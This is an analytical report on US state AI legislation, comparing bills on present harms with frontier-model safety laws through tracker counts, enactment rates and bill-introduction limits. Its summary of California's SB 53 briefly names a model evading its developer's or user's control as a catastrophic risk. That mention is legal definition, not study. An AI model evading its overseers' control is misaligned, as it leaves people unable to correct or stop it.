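# Do bills on present AI harms crowd out or ease the passage of frontier AI laws?

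## The two kinds of AI bill and how they could affect each other

Most American law on artificial intelligence comes from the states. Congress has passed narrow measures, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on intimate images posted without the subject's consent, but no general AI statute. State legislators introduced more than 1,500 bills touching on AI in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by Engine, an advocacy group for startups.

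Many of those bills concern harms that AI systems already cause, such as fake nude images or chatbots that respond badly to suicidal teenagers. Far fewer concern catastrophes that the most capable models might cause. Legislators have limited time, so bills on present harms could crowd out bills on catastrophes. They could also make catastrophe bills easier to pass by giving legislators practice, allies and legal text they can reuse.

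### Present-harm bills and frontier bills

A *present-harm bill* is a bill on a harm that AI already causes. The main types look like this:

- Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video. On May 7, 2026 Minnesota passed HF 1606, a ban on "nudification" tools, which *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) sets beside other states' laws on fake intimate images. For elections, California's governor Gavin Newsom signed three bills in 2024 that restrict deceptive AI-made political content, according to the magazine Reason.
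- Automated decisions affect people's jobs, loans, housing or health care. Colorado's HB 1139 of 2026, one of Engine's examples, bars health insurers from denying coverage solely on the basis of AI-generated group data, and a qualified person must make the final call on any denial that an AI recommends.
- Companion chatbots are systems that, in the words of an analysis for the California Legislature, can meet "a user's social needs" and keep up a relationship over many conversations. California's SB 243 of 2025 makes operators tell users that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) also makes them keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.
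- Disclosure bills simply make AI use visible. Maine's 2025 law requires businesses to disclose when a consumer is talking to an AI.

A *frontier bill* puts duties on the developers of the most capable AI models because of catastrophic risk, typically by requiring a safety plan. Under California's SB 53, large developers must write, publish and follow a document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. According to the legislative staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological,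 radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

Frontier bills are rare. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, put 2.9% of that year's industry-facing state AI bills under frontier or foundation models (large general-purpose models), compared with 11.7% under automated decisions and high-risk AI.

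The two kinds of bill differ in why they impose a duty, but they can use similar legal tools. The version of SB 243 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed required chatbot operators to undergo regular third-party audits, which also appear in some frontier bills. SB 243 is still a present-harm bill because the audits were meant to protect vulnerable users.

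Some bills address both present harms and frontier AI. Connecticut's SB 5 of 2026 is an *omnibus bill*, which covers several distinct AI problems, including chatbots, youth safety and frontier developers. Engine describes it as regulating frontier developers. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found only one frontier provision in what Connecticut enacted, a protection for whistleblowers, and no duty to assess risks or report incidents. By his more specific account, Connecticut has only part of a frontier law, and counting it as a full one would overstate the evidence that omnibus bills help frontier laws pass.

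Four frontier measures matter most for what follows:

- California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature with provisions that included liability for developers, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) ranks among its most controversial, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024.
- California's SB 53, Wiener's lighter successor, became the first frontier safety law in the country when Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports.
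- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025 and, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, made Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require annual independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

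### How a state bill becomes law, and where it dies

State legislatures differ in detail, but California's procedure is a reasonable guide to the rest, and SB 53 went through all of it.

A bill starts with an idea, often from outside the legislature. According to the California State Assembly's guide for citizens, a person or group persuades a member to take up the idea, and the member sends it to the Legislative Counsel's Office for drafting. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action backed SB 53. Californians call such groups a bill's sponsors, but in most writing on legislatures the *prime sponsor* is the legislator who formally introduces the bill and manages its passage. For SB 53 that was Wiener. Some ideas fail at this stage. The California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill* gives the limit as 35 bills per member in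 a two-year session, and an idea that no member chooses leaves no public trace.

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025. After a bill is introduced, a rules committee assigns it to a policy committee, which normally cannot hear it for 30 days. *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018), which forecasts the fate of bills in all 50 states, reports that most legislation stalls in committee and that on average 41% of bills receive floor action. AI bills stall as well, and by Gluck and colleagues' count, 19 of the 2025 bills on high-risk AI and automated decisions never moved past introduction. SB 53 cleared the Assembly's privacy committee 10–0. The same committee handled SB 243, the companion chatbot bill, so if the two kinds of bill compete for hearing time anywhere, it should be in committees like this one.

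Bills that cost the state money go next to a fiscal committee. In California, any bill with an estimated cost of $50,000 or more goes on a holding list called the "suspense file". Each chamber's appropriations committee clears its list twice a year, each time in a single rapid hearing. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers the state capitol, reported that the Assembly committee moved 82 bills onto the list in under two minutes. Between a quarter and a third of the bills on the list usually die, and few people outside the capitol learn why. In May 2025 the Senate committee held back 125 of 432 bills, or 29%, according to a count by the lobbyist Micheli (2025).

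Few bills die in floor votes by comparison. An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, and leaders seldom call a vote they expect to lose. Of the 2,403 California bills that died in the two-year session ending in 2024, CalMatters found that only 25 died because a majority voted "no".

The bill then goes through the same process in the second chamber, where it may change substantially. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on May 28, 2025. Wiener added the transparency duties for developers only in July, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes, so the May vote does not show overwhelming support for frontier regulation. Further amendments in the Assembly dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12, according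 to the bill history in Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). When the second chamber amends a bill, the first chamber has to accept the changes before the bill can go to the governor.

The governor normally has 12 days to sign, veto or let the bill become law unsigned. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. SB 1047 passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

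A bill can run out of time at any of these stages. *AI Watermarking* (2026) tracked 43 legislative documents on marking AI-made content, 32 of them from US states and the rest from Congress and the EU. Seven became law. Most of the failures were bills that expired automatically because they were still pending when the legislative period ended.

Other states kill bills at different stages. In Massachusetts, nearly every bill leaves committee, but only a small share then wins a floor vote, according to the legal data company LexisNexis. Colorado gives every bill a hearing, according to *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States* (Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman, 2024), which tracked about 1.8 million state bills. So a bill's failure to get a hearing could be informative in California but could hardly happen in Colorado.

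### Displacement, facilitation or neither

*Displacement* is the claim that present-harm bills use up bandwidth or goodwill that frontier bills would otherwise get. *Legislative bandwidth* means the bill slots, hearing time, staff work and leadership attention available to a legislature in one session. If these are fixed, time spent on a deepfake bill can't be spent on other bills. Legislatures do seem stretched. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state AI policy, reports that policymakers often struggle because they lack technical expertise and institutional resources. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) sorts AI harms into six categories, from disinformation to psychological harm, and warns that lawmakers without a clear goal risk being overwhelmed by them. Neither work measured whether a frontier bill lost bandwidth or goodwill as a result, so neither establishes displacement.

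A large number of AI bills can also reduce support for each one. An essay in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, attacked the RAISE Act for its inspection requirement and added that the act was "just one out of 1,000 bills". By that argument, hundreds of bills count against RAISE even though its sponsors didn't write them. Disputes among advocates can also weaken support for both kinds of bill. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) warned that the quarrel over whether to regulate present or future AI risks was undermining the case for regulating either.

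*Facilitation* is the opposite claim, that present-harm bills make frontier bills easier to write, sponsor, pass or defend. An early version of the idea concerned scholars. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that researchers worried about near-term and long-term AI problems should seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal notion under which people settle on what to do while still disagreeing about why. Later writers moved the argument to politics:

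- Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* points to the breadth of support for protecting minors, including a figure of 90% of Americans who want Congress to put children's safety from AI ahead of growth in the tech sector.
- Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, argues that frontier safety advocates gain from a general appetite for AI regulation, and that everyone who cared about any AI harm could unite against a federal ban on state AI laws.
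- Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* observes that the two camps face the same opponents, who dismiss both sets of concerns.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank critical of these laws, also reports in *AI Policy Contagion* that some states are pairing child-safety rules with frontier mandates, partly to get around President Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

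These arguments are plausible but mostly untested. A voter who wants chatbots kept away from children may or may not support safety plans for models that could help build a weapon. Civil society groups, labor, AI safety groups and the developer Anthropic all supported SB 53, which is the kind of coalition one would expect if bills on present harms ease the passage of frontier laws. But it isn't clear from a list of supporters whether earlier bills on present harms brought any of them together.

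The two kinds of bill may also have little effect on each other. Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, a newsletter essay, accepts the figure of 1,000 state AI bills but holds that the vast majority are "not worthy of concern", with many only ordering an agency to write a report. Such bills take little time away from other legislation and teach legislators little. Frontier laws might then depend on other factors, above all party control. Babwah Brennen says "blue states" are slowly advancing frontier regulation, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) found that Republican-led states were failing to move AI bills while the White House pressed for a national standard.

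Each of the three possibilities implies something different about the record.

| What to look at | Displacement | Facilitation | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How frontier bills die | Without a vote, and more often in sessions crowded with other AI bills; opponents cite the total number of bills | Late, after hearings, over their own content; they return with a larger coalition | At the same rate whatever the load of other AI bills |
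| Who sponsors them | Legislators with few other AI bills | Legislators who earlier passed present-harm bills | Legislators with no particular AI record |
| What text they use | Little from present-harm laws; negotiators cut frontier parts from omnibus bills to save the rest | Definitions, reporting duties and enforcement clauses from present-harm laws | Text from other frontier bills and from companies' own safety policies |
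| Which states pass them | States with few competing AI bills | States that passed present-harm laws early and often | States with the right party in control or a large AI industry, whatever they did before |

Several of these predictions are weaker tests than they look. Nearly all California bills that die do so without a vote, whatever their subject, so such deaths are evidence of displacement only if they are more common among frontier bills than among comparable bills outside AI. Shared text is evidence of facilitation only if it came from a present-harm law. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk does not meet this test, because it was copied from another frontier law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the definition is virtually identical to California's and New York's.

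Evidence from sponsorship has a similar problem. Bucchianeri and colleagues score legislators by how far their bills advance, with the average legislator at 1. Other things equal, majority-party members scored 0.37 higher than minority-party members, and committee chairs scored a further 0.5 higher. A senior chair who passes a chatbot law and then a frontier law may just be good at passing laws. Comparisons between states have the same problem, since a legislature that passes a lot of technology law will pass both kinds even if neither helped the other.

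Bills on present harms can also displace a frontier bill at first and help it later. A frontier bill might miss its committee hearing this spring because the calendar is full of chatbot bills. Two years later, a legislator who has already taken one of those chatbot bills to the governor's desk might sponsor it.

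## How many AI bills there are, and what the counts measure

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, while Gluck and colleagues counted 210. The figures differ because MultiState tracks legislation for hundreds of clients and includes any bill they might care about, whereas Gluck and colleagues included only bills that could affect companies building or using AI. People tend to cite the figure that suits their argument. David Sacks, a White House adviser who wants federal law to override state AI laws, cited "1,200" bills, and the Institute for Family Studies (2026) replied that only 136 had become law.

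The choice of figure also affects how much displacement seems likely. Many of the 1,208 bills never reach the committees and staff that a frontier bill needs, so counting them all as competitors for legislative time makes legislatures look more overloaded than they are.

### The totals, tracker by tracker

Four organisations produce most of the figures in circulation. MultiState has the longest series, and Longterm Wiki holds a copy of its 2026 tracker from March 20. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves lawmakers and their staff, keeps a public database. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) uses NCSL's figures, and *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) uses NCSL's figures for bills on the private sector. The other two organisations are the Future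 of Privacy Forum, where Gluck and colleagues work, and New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counts laws and is directed by Babwah Brennen.

| Tracker | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, anything AI-related | under 200 bills | 634 bills, 99 laws | 1,208 bills, 144 laws | 1,561 bills by March |
| NCSL, all AI bills, from Free State Foundation | – | – | over 1,000 bills | over 800 bills, 14 enacted or adopted by March 20 |
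| NCSL, private sector only, from Botero and Zweifel-Keegan | 86 bills | – | 589 bills | – |
| Future of Privacy Forum, from Gluck and colleagues | – | – | 210 bills, 20 "enacted" | – |
| NYU, laws only, from Babwah Brennen | – | – | 159 laws | 109 laws by July 1 |

Counts of AI bills and laws vary slightly within a single tracker and much more between trackers. MultiState's public tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, lists 635 bills for 2024 and 145 laws for 2025, each one higher than the figure in its year-end review. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, put the number of 2025 laws at roughly 100, in 38 states, while NYU found 159, in 46 states.

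The growth in AI bills is more certain than their total number. MultiState's count rose at least sixfold between 2023 and 2025, and NCSL's much narrower private-sector count rose almost sevenfold.

Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, but had enacted fewer laws by the middle of the year. MultiState's March count of bills was 29% above its total for all of 2025, while NYU's July 1 count of laws was 10% lower than a year earlier. This could be because legislatures were running out of capacity, but there are other possible explanations. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and Babwah Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states enacting AI laws.

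The July figure also leaves out laws signed in the autumn. California's governor signed 13 AI laws and more than a dozen bills on children's online safety, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). New York's governor signed a law on companion chatbots in late October. Jones (2026) summarizes the trade association CCIA's December review of the year in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. The summary states that nearly every state in session introduced AI legislation, but it gives no total.

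### Why the totals differ

Most of the gap comes from how each tracker defines an AI bill. MultiState's definition covers self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and money for AI education. It also covers "right to compute" bills, which limit a state's power to restrict AI, so a rising total doesn't necessarily mean more regulation. Gluck and colleagues leave out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections and housing. These exclusions remove many present-harm bills, because states often deal with deepfakes through criminal or election law.

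On March 20, 2026, MultiState's tracker listed 1,561 AI bills and NCSL's listed just over 800. Because both counts are from the same day, the roughly twofold difference comes from how the trackers count bills, not from what legislatures did. A similar gap appears within Colorado, where the tracker run by CAID (2026) lists 108 AI-related bills, but AI is the primary subject of only 38.

Topic labels vary even more. The Free State Foundation counted 22 chatbot bills in NCSL's database as of March. Early in the same session, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found more than 60 bills mainly about chatbots.

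Some differences come from procedure. In New York and several other states, legislators introduce the same bill in both chambers, as companion bills. MultiState counts New York's companion bills separately at introduction but merges them when they become law (*2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). The RAISE Act therefore counts as two bills and one law.

Carry-over rules can also distort the counts. Of the 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills continue from the first year. In the other 21, sponsors had to introduce their bills again, so a tracker can count one proposal twice. Vermont's S 23, on AI videos of political candidates, had a 2025 bill number and became law in 2026. A tracker that counts new bills by year would include it in the bills for 2025 and the laws for 2026.

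Resolutions, which usually express a chamber's opinion or set up a study, also add noise to the counts. The Free State Foundation reports that 13 states had "enacted or adopted" 14 measures. NCSL's figure probably includes some resolutions, because "adopted" is the usual word for them.

Finally, a bill counted as "enacted" may not have become law. Gluck and colleagues used the word for any bill that had passed both chambers, and nine of their 20 were still waiting for a governor's decision. At least two of those nine were vetoed, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026): California's AB 1064, on children's use of chatbots, and SB 11, on digital replicas.

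### How often AI bills become law

An *enactment rate* is the number of laws divided by the number of bills within one tracker's count. The figures above give these rates:

- MultiState's rate was 15.6% in 2024 and 11.9% in 2025. The number of laws grew by 45%, but the number of bills grew by about 90%.
- The Future of Privacy Forum's rate for 2025 was 9.5% on its own definition. Without the two vetoed bills it was at most 8.6%.
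- The NCSL figures for 2026 give less than 2%, simply because most sessions were still running on March 20.
- For 2023, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, report 191 state bills and 14 laws, or 7.3%.

These rates aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the passage rate doubled between 2023 and 2024, or that bills regulating companies do only slightly worse (9.5%) than AI bills in general (11.9%). MultiState's count of laws includes 27 with no mandates, such as those creating study groups, which are presumably easier to pass. Including them raises its passage rate. Its count of bills is also higher because of the New York companions, which lowers the rate. The size of each effect is unknown.

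Comparisons within one tracker are more reliable than comparisons across trackers. MultiState says that less than 15% of all state bills become law on average, so AI bills seem to pass at a fairly ordinary rate. In its data, the share of AI bills that became law fell as the number of bills grew. Crowding out would produce that pattern, but so would a rush of hasty bills that nobody expected to pass.

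Enactment rates by topic need even more care, because many laws fit more than one topic. Gluck and colleagues report rates of 15% for bills on particular uses of AI, 24% for bills on particular technologies and 26% for bills on liability and accountability. Their lists of enacted laws for these three groups have 27 entries but cover only 20 laws, and the frontier laws of California and New York each appear twice.

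### What the bills are about

The Future of Privacy Forum's breakdown for 2025 is the most useful for comparing frontier bills with other bills that affect companies. These are some of its categories:

| Category | Share of bills, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Government use of AI | 14.6% |
| Automated decisions and high-risk AI | 11.7% |
| Generative AI | 10.9% |
| Employment | 9.6% |
| Health | 8.8% |
| "AI safety" | 5.4% |
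| Chatbots | 3.8% |
| Frontier or foundation models | 2.9% |

The last share amounts to six or seven bills. It's hard to be more exact because the percentages don't quite fit a total of 210. The smallest category, finance, has 0.4%, which would be less than one bill out of 210. The shares fit a total of about 239 much better. Gluck and colleagues name frontier bills in California, New York, Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois. They don't define their "AI safety" category, but if every bill in it also counted as a frontier bill, the frontier share would rise to only 8.3%.

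The share falls to 0.6% when the seven bills are divided by MultiState's broader count of 1,208. University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, which reviewed more than 1,000 bills, found that the most common theme was how government uses and oversees AI, with 223 bills.

The mix of laws is different again. MultiState sorted the 144 laws of 2025 by what they require:

- 67 restrict deepfakes.
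- 28 put specific mandates on private developers or users of AI.
- 27 contain no mandates.
- 22 bind only the public sector.

Two of the 28 are the frontier laws. Frontier laws were 1.4% of the laws in MultiState's count, while frontier bills were about 0.6% of the bills. The difference is larger in the narrower count, where two of the six or seven frontier bills became law (roughly 30%), compared with about 8% of the rest.

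This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the simplest version of displacement, in which frontier bills fail more often than other AI bills because the others are so numerous. There were so few frontier bills that one different decision by a governor would have halved their rate. Both laws also came from states where Democrats control the government, and the national rate doesn't show how the same bills would have done with fewer competitors. It also leaves out frontier bills that legislators never introduced because they were busy with something else.

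The rise in chatbot bills in 2026 provides a rough test of whether bills on present harms crowd out or ease the passage of frontier AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's chatbot category held eight or nine bills in 2025. By July 2026, Babwah Brennen had counted more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and 14 laws. Engine and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) both give a figure close to 100 bills. Later signings in California and New York would bring the number of laws to at least 16. The New York signing was reported in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

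If chatbot bills push out frontier bills, the effect should have started to show in 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen in state capitols", but they also report that lawmakers "doubled down" on frontier models, with proposals under consideration in at least a dozen states. Babwah Brennen reports only "a handful" of states with bills like California's and New York's, but even that is hard to read as a drop from five states in 2025.

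The number of new frontier laws fell from two in 2025 to one in 2026, not counting Connecticut's partial law. A drop that small could easily be chance, and federal opposition to state AI laws also grew over that period.

The two kinds of bill are also becoming harder to count separately. Frontier bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and one of several in Illinois, combined duties on catastrophic risk with a requirement that developers publish plans for protecting children. A tracker that gives each bill only one label has to count these as one kind or the other.

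### AI's share of a legislature's work

Most state bills are about subjects other than AI. *California's Limits on Bill Introductions* (Micheli, 2022) cites NCSL data showing that more than 100,000 bills enter state legislatures each year. The 1,208 AI bills MultiState counted would be at most 1.2% of that total, and the 1,561 it counted in early 2026 would be at most 1.6%.

The denominator is a round number from before the AI boom, and the real total varies from year to year, but the share isn't very sensitive to it. If the 2025 total were 150,000, the share would be 0.8%. Even on the broadest count, AI accounts for roughly one state bill in a hundred, so AI bills are unlikely to fill a legislature's calendar.

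AI bills could be a small share of a legislature's bills and still take up much of the calendar of the committee that a frontier bill has to get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chamber receives 2,500 bills in a year and 50 of them, or 2%, concern AI. If 40 of those go to a technology committee that hears 100 bills in total, AI makes up 40% of its workload. Limits on how many bills each legislator may introduce could also make AI bills compete with each other, if only a few legislators specialise in technology.

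Trackers usually sort bills by state and topic, so they don't show which bills are on a committee's docket. In one partial count, LexBlog (2026) found that 17 of the privacy and AI bills it follows cleared California's appropriations committees around the May 15, 2026 deadline. By comparison, the state Senate's appropriations committee alone released 307 bills from its suspense file in May 2025. Seventeen is less than 6% of that, and some of the 17 were privacy bills with little to do with AI.

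AI bills therefore seem to be a small part of the work of committees that handle every subject. Any shortage of hearing time is more likely in specialist committees, such as the Assembly privacy committee.

### AI bills in Congress

Congress takes up fewer AI bills than the states and passes almost none. Hatz and colleagues report 88 AI bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. MultiState counted 107 in 2024. The apparent fall may mean little, because the figures come from different counts and bills introduced in 2023 remained pending through 2024 without reintroduction. For 2023 to 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists one federal law with implications for private AI companies, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and 27 state measures that meet the same narrow standard.

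The number of AI bills in Congress also depends on how lawmakers package them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft covering research funding, classroom teaching and safety rules for the largest models. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan split it up instead, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. A tracker would count 11 bills where it might have counted one, even though the policy is much the same.

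The catastrophic-risk rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is before the Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September it had not yet had a hearing, though Obernolte hoped to get one in November. The 11 bills can't have taken its hearing slot, because they went through a different committee with its own calendar. They might compete with it for time on the House floor, which none of them had reached by then. But Obernolte has suggested combining the pieces into one bill for a vote in December. If that happens, the less contentious parts could help the frontier rules pass.

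## Where legislatures run short: bill limits, calendars and committees

A present-harm bill can displace a frontier bill only if three conditions hold: a stage of the legislative process is full, both bills need the same slot at that stage, and whoever assigns the slot ranks the present-harm bill higher. If any condition fails, both bills can go ahead, even in a busy legislature.

Legislatures limit bills at different stages. Colorado strictly limits how many bills a legislator may introduce but guarantees each bill a committee vote. California allows far more bills per legislator, and its committees can let a bill die without explaining why.

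### Limits on introducing bills

A *bill introduction limit* caps how many bills one legislator may introduce in a session. Leary, Stockwell and Garlick count 15 states with one in *State Legislative Rules Shape Bill Advancement and Passage Rates*, a student research poster from the College of New Jersey. In the table below, the number of slots is the limit multiplied by the number of legislators.

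| State | Limit per legislator | Slots | Bills introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 5 a year | 500 | 626 in 2026 |
| California | 35 in two years | 4,200 | 4,148 by the February deadlines of 2025 and 2026 |
| Nebraska | 20 a session | 980 | about 700 a session before the limit |
| Oregon, short session | 2 | 180 | – |
| Oregon, long session | none | no limit | over 3,400 in 2025 |

Colorado's limit is the strictest of these for a full-length session. The Colorado General Assembly's *Joint Rule 24* (2024) lets a member request at most two of their five bills after the December 1 before the session. A legislator who wants to use all five must therefore choose at least three topics before the session opens in January, and may have no bills left for a problem that comes up in February.

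Many Colorado bills have more than one prime sponsor, which can use up slots faster. A bill can have four, two in each chamber. In *To Prime or to Joint Prime*, a guide for Colorado legislators, Dahlberg explains that both sponsors in the chamber where the bill starts must count it against their five, but sponsors in the second chamber don't have to. If every bill had two sponsors in its first chamber, 500 slots would be enough for only 250 bills. A legislator with no slots left can still be a prime sponsor of a frontier bill in the second chamber, as long as someone in the first chamber introduces it.

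Colorado legislators introduced 626 bills in 2026, according to Colorado Broadcasters Association's *2026 Colorado Legislative Session Recap* (2026). At least 126 of them must have come from outside the ordinary slots, and probably many more, given how many slots joint sponsors use up. The exemptions, as listed by King (2026), in *Historical Information on Specific Legislative Rules and Constitutional Provisions*, cover four types of bill:

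- appropriations bills
- bills from interim committees, which meet between sessions
- bills from permanent committees created by statute
- "sunset" bills, which decide whether an expiring program continues.

The main budget bill and the 64 measures that accompanied it account for 65 of the 626.

Colorado legislators need leaders' permission to introduce a late bill or more than five bills. Each chamber has a Committee on Delayed Bills made up of three leaders, and two of them must agree before a member can introduce a sixth bill, according to *Are there Too Many Bills?*, an explainer that Colorado Senate Republicans wrote with a former majority leader. Leaders can also allow a bill near the end of the session. SB 189, the latest rewrite of Colorado's 2024 AI law, was introduced on May 1, 2026, with 12 days left in the session.

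These exceptions make it unlikely that any bill leaders want would be crowded out at this stage. A frontier bill would fail to get a slot only if its sponsor had already used all five, no colleague in the same chamber would use one for it, and leaders refused an extra. That could easily happen to a bill with only one enthusiastic backer, but such a bill would probably have trouble passing even without a limit.

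AI bills take up a modest share of the 500 slots. CAID's tracker lists 38 Colorado bills that are mainly about AI. Even if all 38 were from one session and each had two sponsors in its first chamber, they would use 76 slots, or 15%. That share would rise under a 2026 proposal, listed by BillTrack50, to cut the limit from five bills to three, which would leave 300 slots.

For the session that began in December 2024, California's legislative leaders cut the limit on bills per member from 50 to 35 in the Assembly and from 40 to 35 in the Senate, CalMatters reported. This reduced the total number of bills allowed from 5,600 to 4,200. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas said he wanted members to have "the greatest possible bandwidth" for laws on affordability and prosperity.

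Under the old limits, California legislators introduced 4,821 bills in the 2023–24 session, or 86% of the 5,600 allowed. But 19 of the 40 senators and 24 of the 80 Assembly members reached their individual limits or exceeded them with a waiver.

Hardly any slots are left over under the new limit. Micheli (2026), in *A Historic Look at Bill Introductions in the California Legislature*, counts 2,350 bills introduced by the 2025 deadline and 1,798 by the 2026 deadline, which together equal 99% of the 4,200 slots. The Senate had 1,400 slots and introduced 1,411 bills, so some must have come from waivers or from committees, whose bills have traditionally been exempt. The 2026 total was the lowest in 20 years, which makes sense if many members had used most of their 35 bills in the first year.

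The limit seems to affect how many bills legislators introduce. Introductions by the February deadlines fell by 17% in the Assembly, where the limit was cut more, and by 8% in the Senate, compared with the previous two-year session. When the Assembly raised its limit from 30 to 50 in 2017, introductions for that session rose by 12% in the Assembly and 2% in the Senate, compared with the session before. These comparisons are rough, and the recent fall is exaggerated because 2023 was an unusually busy year.

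The tighter limit doesn't necessarily push out frontier bills, because a senator who has to cut a list from 40 bills to 35 will drop the five least important. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, early in the first session under the new limit, and it became law that year. A frontier bill is more at risk if a legislator agrees to carry it as a favor to an advocacy group and would rather use the slot for a local issue.

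Nebraska's limit is probably too high to have much effect. Senators voted 31–15 to limit themselves to 20 bills each per session from 2025, according to Osmond Republican's *Senators cap the number of bills they can propose*. They had introduced about 1,400 bills over the previous two sessions, or roughly 14 per senator per session. Senator Ben Hansen, who wrote the rule, originally proposed a limit of 14, which would have forced many of his colleagues to choose which bills to introduce.

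Oregon's short session is the clearest case for displacement at the introduction stage. It lasts 35 days in even-numbered years, and each member may introduce two bills, so a member who introduces one on chatbots has one left. One of the other 89 members can introduce the frontier bill instead, or the sponsor can wait for the following year's long session, which has no bill limit. Columbia Gorge News (2026) reports that Representative Paul Evans filed more than 300 bills in the 2025 long session.

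Oregon's leaders want to limit the long session too. At its first hearing, HB 4002 of 2026 would have allowed each member 30 bills, according to KLCC's *Oregon lawmakers propose a bill to limit bills* (2026). Columbia Gorge News later reported a limit of 25. House Speaker Julie Fahey argued that the number of bills makes it harder for legislators in both parties "to get a hearing on their bills". Her argument describes a general form of displacement, in which bills on any subject crowd each other.

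Elsewhere, many limits have applied only to bills filed late. NCSL's 1996 survey, *Inside the Legislative Process*, found 21 chambers with limits, 11 of which let members file unlimited bills before the session or a set date. Some of these rules will have changed since. The 21 did not include chambers in New York or Illinois, which have since passed frontier AI laws.

In Idaho the shortage is in drafting, before bills are introduced. Staff drafted 1,378 pieces of legislation in 2025, up from 1,046 in 2022, according to Spokane Public Radio's *As Idaho Legislature bills hit ‘problematic levels’* (2026). Senator Jim Guthrie proposed limiting each legislator to 10 finished drafts a year because the volume "creates logjams for bill drafters". All bills go through the same drafters, so a rush of AI bills on present harms could hold up a frontier bill. This would mostly delay the frontier bill,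 and the delay would stop it only if it then missed a deadline.

### Session length and deadlines

Colorado's legislature meets for at most 120 days a year, Utah's for seven weeks, and Texas's in regular session only every second year. Within the session, most chambers set deadlines. Erickson (2018), in *Presentation to the Legislative Process Reform Informational Meeting*, testimony by an NCSL specialist in legislative procedure, gives the share of chambers that use each type:

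| Deadline | Share of chambers |
|---|---|
| Introducing bills | about 75% |
| Committee action | about 50% |
| Passing the first chamber | about 50% |
| Passing the second chamber | about 40% |
| Agreeing on a final text in a conference committee | about 33% |

A bill must pass its first chamber and cross to the other by the *crossover deadline*. This creates a rush in the middle of the session, in addition to the one at the end.

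How much a missed deadline matters depends partly on whether a state's carry-over rules let a stalled frontier bill continue the next year. Texas doesn't allow this, so the sponsor would have to start again two years later. The same amount of crowding could therefore delay a frontier law by a few months in one state and by two years in another.

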